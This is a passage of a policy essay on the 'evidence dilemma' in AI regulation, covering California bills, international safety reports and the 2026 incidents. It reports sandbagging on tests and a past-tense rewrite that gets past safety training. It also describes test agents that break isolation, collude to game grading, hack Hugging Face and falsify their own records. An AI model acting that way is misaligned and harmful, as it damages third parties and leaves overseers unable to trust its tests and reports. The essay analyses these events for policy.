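Casper and colleagues compare the resulting debate to those over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies kept asking for more research to delay regulation. They print three quotations with the subjects removed and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco. The physicist Fred Singer wrote another in 1990 to argue against action on climate change. The third comes from a letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom.

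The close similarity of the quotations shows only that people use the same words in good and bad arguments. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence. In 2024 the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties was thin. The comparison also includes only risks that turned out to be real. Someone who asked for more evidence before the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 would have sounded the same, and would have been right. The history does show that an industry's call for more research is no reason to think the research will get done.

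Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass process rules, because these rules produce evidence.

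In the debate over thresholds based on computing power, the harm from a bad threshold depends on what the rule requires. A ban on models above the threshold may block something valuable, but if developers only have to register those models, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

They propose 15 objectives for evidence-seeking policies, which are rules meant mainly to produce or reveal evidence. One is a government institute to study AI risks. Nine would require developers to register their most advanced models and document details such as risk assessments, security, computing power and any shutdown procedures. Two would make redacted versions of those documents public and let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

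They then checked seven jurisdictions against the list. Adding up their ratings gives the position in February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Fully met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

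Canada, the UK and the US had each met only one objective, setting up a government AI institute. They could study AI risks, but by this count they had no law in force that required developers to supply the information. The ratings cover which rules exist, however, and a developer could still file a required report that contains no useful information.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that the biggest companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second point is less reassuring for small companies that haven't made those promises.

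The other objection is that the information will lead to stricter regulation or lawsuits. They answer that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They add that without such rules, companies have a reason not to look for dangers. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers that an opponent could later use in court.

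The reply is persuasive on disclosure, but it shows that process and substance aren't fully separate. Casper and colleagues hope that courts and the public will push developers to match their most careful competitors. A company under that pressure may change what it builds, even though no regulator has decided that a particular danger is real.

Their sharpest charge is that five of the seventeen researchers, Li, Pineau, Varoquaux, Stoica and Liang, had ties to AI businesses that the 2024 article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 a note appeared on the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't specify them. Readers deserved to know about these ties when deciding how far to trust the authors' judgment. The ties don't show that the argument is wrong, though,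 and the twelve other researchers who signed the article don't face this charge.

### The positions move closer

The two groups had some ties. Bommasani and Casper had both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. In July 2025 all seventeen researchers, with three new co-authors, published a second article in *Science*, where they cite the evidence dilemma and conclude that policymakers "should not remain idle". They acknowledge that people have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and give tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. This time they also list their company ties.

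Bommasani gave the same warning in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), and said the aim was to speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it would not paralyze governments. The 2024 article had mostly called for further study of what companies should disclose. The new one drops the demand for a "high evidentiary standard" and recommends that governments require major companies to reveal more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials. It also recommends that governments encourage testing before release, track harms afterward, and protect outside researchers from legal action when they test models in good faith. At present, a researcher who tries to get around a model's safeguards to study them may be breaking the company's terms of service.

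Most of these proposals would fit on Casper and colleagues' list. One remaining disagreement is over compulsion. Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require outside risk assessments, while the *Science* paper proposes incentives for testing. The paper also questions thresholds based on computing power, which Casper and colleagues defend as a tolerable way to decide who must report.

The larger disagreement is about what to do about substantive rules in the meantime. The *Science* paper calls for governments to prioritize measures backed by good evidence, and emphasizes marginal risk and defenses outside the AI industry, such as controls on biological materials. Casper and colleagues suspect that the evidence will stay skewed while the industry produces so much of it, so a danger could remain poorly documented because nobody with access had a reason to study it. Neither paper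 specifies how much evidence would justify a ban or a mandatory safeguard, which was the question SB 1047 had raised.

### Two uses of the term

After the veto, Newsom asked experts to help develop a new approach. Courthouse News named Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who all later signed the *Science* article. Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It uses the evidence dilemma to argue for transparency, access for outside researchers and incident reporting, and the state based SB 53 on it.

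The group also accepts as evidence both harms that have already happened and predictions from modeling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. By this standard, policymakers can act before anyone is harmed, and the fact that nobody has yet used AI to cause mass deaths doesn't settle whether they should. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a simulation.

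The group adds that early choices about a technology can last, as they did with the internet. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues worried about committing to laws too soon. The California group argues that leaving a technology unregulated also commits a society to a course, much as Collingridge had warned.

Google DeepMind, an AI developer, used the term "evidence dilemma" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for building artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, without causing severe harm. Its researchers write that severe harms "necessarily require a precautionary approach", so people have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the dangerous abilities. Announcing the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) said that people must take even a small possibility of harm seriously.

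But if a risk depends on abilities that no foreseeable improvement would produce, the researchers wait for more evidence before preparing for it. This is sensible only if they will see those abilities coming, and they assume they will because they expect progress to be roughly continuous. The *International AI Safety Report* bases its version of the dilemma on the opposite worry, that abilities may improve suddenly.

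Some evidence from 2025 supports the worry. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, the California group found that in the three months after its March draft, developers had reported "capability jumps" related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These reports aren't decisive, because companies often rate such risks on a scale with only a few levels, so a steady rise can look like a jump when it moves a model from one level to the next.

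Some evidence also suggests that AI models' abilities improve gradually. Lofgren and Eshoo had cited a statistical analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who found that many apparent leaps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

All-or-nothing scoring is right for some dangers, though. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the attack about once in 200 tries. At 99 percent, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. DeepMind's assumption could be true of the individual steps even if models went from rarely completing the attack to completing it more often than not within one or two generations.

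The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that AI may speed up the development of better AI, so even continuous progress could leave too little time to build a safeguard. Deferring a risk is therefore safest when someone is measuring the steps that lead to it and can start work while models still fail at most of them. DeepMind can measure its own models throughout training, but a government that first sees a model shortly before its release may see only a sudden jump in capability.

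## New wording and new evidence, 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to an information gap between AI companies and outsiders, including governments, which usually see much less of a model than its developer does. In 2025, the report's experts attributed the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI advances. They still write that capabilities change faster than anyone can collect evidence about the effects. The new explanation is more useful because governments can fund research and require companies to disclose what they know, but they can't make AI progress predictable.

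The stated aim of the whole report is now to help policymakers navigate the dilemma. The experts covered only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced capabilities, because the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. They dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright.

The warning about early action became stronger. In 2025 the wording was that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". Now it is that they might be "ineffective or even harmful", and the executive summary adds the danger of "entrenching" measures that don't work. An unnecessary measure wastes money, but a harmful one can leave people worse off even if the risk is real. For example, a rule that kept everyone from using the strongest models might stop a hospital from finding security flaws in its software before an attacker does. Rules based on the computing power used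 in training could become entrenched. They don't count the computing power a model uses while it answers, which developers now increase to get large improvements, and major legislation to replace them would typically take years.

Meanwhile, the experts softened their warning about waiting. In setting out the dilemma, they no longer say that waiting may "even make mitigation impossible", only that it could leave society "vulnerable". Taken alone, the new wording makes waiting look a little better than it did in 2025. But the new evidence made waiting look worse. Criminals and government-linked attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks, and several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

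American officials commented on earlier drafts of this edition but declined to sign the final version, Bengio confirmed. The content hardly depends on their support, but developers in the US produced nearly two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, so the government with the most power over the leading companies had not endorsed the shared account of the evidence.

### The evaluation gap

If-then commitments depend on tests that detect a danger before it does harm. The evaluation gap is the failure of pre-release tests to predict how a system behaves in real use, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for it. Many tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to. For example, a model may use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Some problems appear only when people use a system. When researchers trained models to sound warm, the models became 10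 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Testers also can't anticipate everything users might try. For example, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

Test results can be wrong in both directions. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, which can produce false alarms. But models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested, which is called sandbagging.

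Sandbagging can make a test much less informative, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and a test catches 90 percent of those models while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the harmless ones. A model that passes has only about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognize the test and hide the ability. A model that passes then has about a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 percent before the test, so the government has learned little from the result.

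This weakens any plan to wait for a warning. In the earlier worked example, with a 10 percent chance that the risk was real, funding a warning system was better than acting at once only if timely evidence arrived in more than about a third of the cases where the risk was real. A government that overrates its tests could easily think its chance of getting timely evidence is above that threshold when it is below.

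The information gap makes the problem worse for outsiders. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they have more capable systems than the public can use. They have some good reasons for secrecy, including security. But outsiders can't check the work by repeating it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Disclosure rules can narrow this gap without doing much about the evaluation gap, because a developer that can't reliably test for a danger has no reliable result to disclose.

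### An objection to the term

Some critics deny that a lack of evidence creates a dilemma at all. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argues that policy should rest on studies that have withstood wide scrutiny and replication. Its author finds it alarming that a high-profile panel would treat the absence of such studies as one side of a dilemma, and thinks calling this a dilemma makes acting on insufficient evidence respectable. The author also objects to the phrases "imminent AI advancements" and "impending risk" in the 2025 report as emotive.

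The complaint about language is weak, because the experts mentioned "impending risk" as something a government might wait for evidence of, right after warning that early measures could prove unnecessary. The essay is stronger on evidence mismatch, the author's term for using evidence for one claim to support another. For example, fast progress on programming tasks that a computer can grade is not in itself evidence of equal progress at everything else.

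A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that without good evidence, choosing it is no more evidence-based than acting. The author answered that the real alternative to spending on AI without evidence is spending on another cause with evidence. That is a fair point about a charity's budget, but it matters much less to a legislature deciding whether companies should report accidents, since that money would not otherwise have gone to a cause with evidence, such as malaria nets.

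The two disagreed less about policy than about principle. The commenter suggested outside audits of the largest training projects, partly to produce the missing evidence, and the author supports research and several kinds of AI policy. The author also recommends the Finnish policy of *huoltovarmuus*, which means keeping society's critical functions going in any crisis, known or unknown, much like the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor favor. They still disagree about drastic measures aimed only at AI, for which the author wants extraordinary evidence.

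### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

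OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to cheat the grading program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grading worked, although they recognized that this was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all small.

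The incident is strong evidence about cyberattacks, since the target was a real company and nobody had told the agents to attack it. It also bears on loss of control, because this time the deception occurred during a company's ordinary work rather than in an artificial setup. But the agents did not escape control permanently, since their runs ended within days. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a passing grade. The incident makes some steps toward a catastrophe more believable without showing that the rest would follow.

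The break-in provides almost no evidence about whether AI can help a novice make a biological weapon, or about AI's effects on jobs or political manipulation. If a government cited it as a reason for new biology rules, that would be evidence mismatch.

The incident supports waiting in that a warning arrived before a catastrophe, but it also supports acting early. The attack began only about three days after the first message on the agents' main message board, too soon for any regulator to have built a safeguard. Some of what the agents achieved also depended on cooperation, so testing agents one at a time may understate what a thousand of them can do.

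The investigators acknowledge that they relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. Their assignment left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

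### A withdrawal and a disclosure law

A month before the break-in, the US government had tried acting early. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic took both models offline. It had released Fable widely that week as a limited version of Mythos, which it had restricted because of fears about cyberattacks.

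The grounds for the order are hard to check. Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company believed that the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) also described reports that officials had found one.

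If that was the whole reason, it was thin support for such a strong measure. Users can sometimes bypass other models' safeguards too, so a bypass doesn't by itself distinguish Fable from its competitors. The important question is how much marginal risk Fable posed once someone had bypassed its safeguards. The order's scope is also puzzling, because an American could use the same bypass.

The order was easy to reverse, which counts in its favor. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported a partial return on June 26, and by July 1 both models were available again. If the alarm was false, the direct loss was less than three weeks of use. But since the government gave no public account of the danger, outsiders can't tell whether it made a mistake or prevented an attack, and they can't use the case to make a better decision next time.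 Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

California's SB 53 has roughly the opposite strengths. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. But Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The California Assembly's analysts described Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 as a response to the evidence dilemma, although he issued it months before the first safety report introduced the term.

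Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, in *Trust but Verify*. They describe it as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials then check the claims. Singer and colleagues call this a "critical first step" that has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. They add that California needs better outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

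Some of the reviewers had a stake in the approach, which makes their admission that the state may not be getting enough information more convincing. Cuéllar was one of the experts Newsom consulted after the veto. Singer and Clare had worked on the 2026 safety report, and the review repeats that report's concern about entrenching ineffective policies.

The July break-in exposed a large gap in SB 53. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public got a detailed account because OpenAI published its findings and let outside investigators in, which the next company might not do. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom told state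 agencies to draw up recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent checks and kill switches.

Evidence-seeking policies therefore have a small evidence dilemma of their own, because lawmakers have to decide which incidents companies must report before they know what the important ones will look like. If they set the threshold too high, they miss an event like July's, and if they set it too low, officials have to read many reports of unimportant incidents. Setting it too low usually does much less harm, which is a good reason to start with a low threshold and raise it later.

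Incident reports alone may not be enough, either. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. That omission is more serious now that AI agents have tried to falsify their own records.

### How much evidence is enough

After the events of the summer, people still disagreed about how much evidence a government needs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a September essay, Cotra (2026) argues that evidence held inside companies cannot support safety standards. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on tests of its behavior may only have learned to do well on those tests. Companies' safety claims are also too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore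 thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing new evidence, and should publish as much of it as possible.

Publication would help competitors learn about each other's safety methods, which they do mainly through public documents because legal and social barriers make private sharing difficult. It would also let outside scientists, who gain less from moving fast than company employees do, take part in setting standards. Readers could judge whether the investigators had done a good job. Cotra concedes that trade secrets limit what can be published, and that the investigation of the July break-in, in which Cotra took part, did not publish its code or its instructions to the AI systems it used. Cotra still thinks companies should keep slowing down on their own whenever they need to, without waiting for standards.

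A chartered engineer who writes under the name prof serious is more worried about acting too soon. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, published in October, prof serious (2026) warns of a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that then prevent the experiments needed to reduce the uncertainty. Gans's model has the same logic when people can discover a harm only by using AI. The engineer adds that technical systems can develop around a rule, so repealing the rule is easier than undoing its effects.

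The essay instead proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use AI, reports of accidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that can quickly restrict a use or require changes to a system. This is more demanding than waiting, because lawmakers would have to create the observatory and the powers behind it before anyone had proved the harm. It should work well for problems that spread over months, but it would do little about a dangerous open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

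In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out a more precautionary plan for Britain in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee found that the country's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation. The institute has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment, and stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone.

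The July break-in is a useful test of all three positions, since it did limited damage but could have been an early sign of something worse:

| | What counts as enough evidence | What follows for the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | For industry standards, published findings that outside scientists can assess for themselves. For a company slowing down, much less | Publish the details so that other companies and scientists can learn from them |
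| prof serious | A harm, a near miss or a test result with a credible technical basis | Act at once on how OpenAI runs such tests |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Before release, the developer's evidence of safety. Afterward, a risk above a limit set by the government | Require a report, and control testing inside companies as well as releases |

The break-in happened inside a company during a test, so a rule requiring evidence before release would have come too late. The committee allowed for this by listing weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap. The first gap on its list was the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, which it insisted the government should decide, answerable to Parliament. Scientists can estimate the chance that a model will help an attacker, but they can't decide how large a chance the public should have to accept. Britain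 has limited power to enforce such a decision, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and a British order to halt deployment would not stop a test in California.
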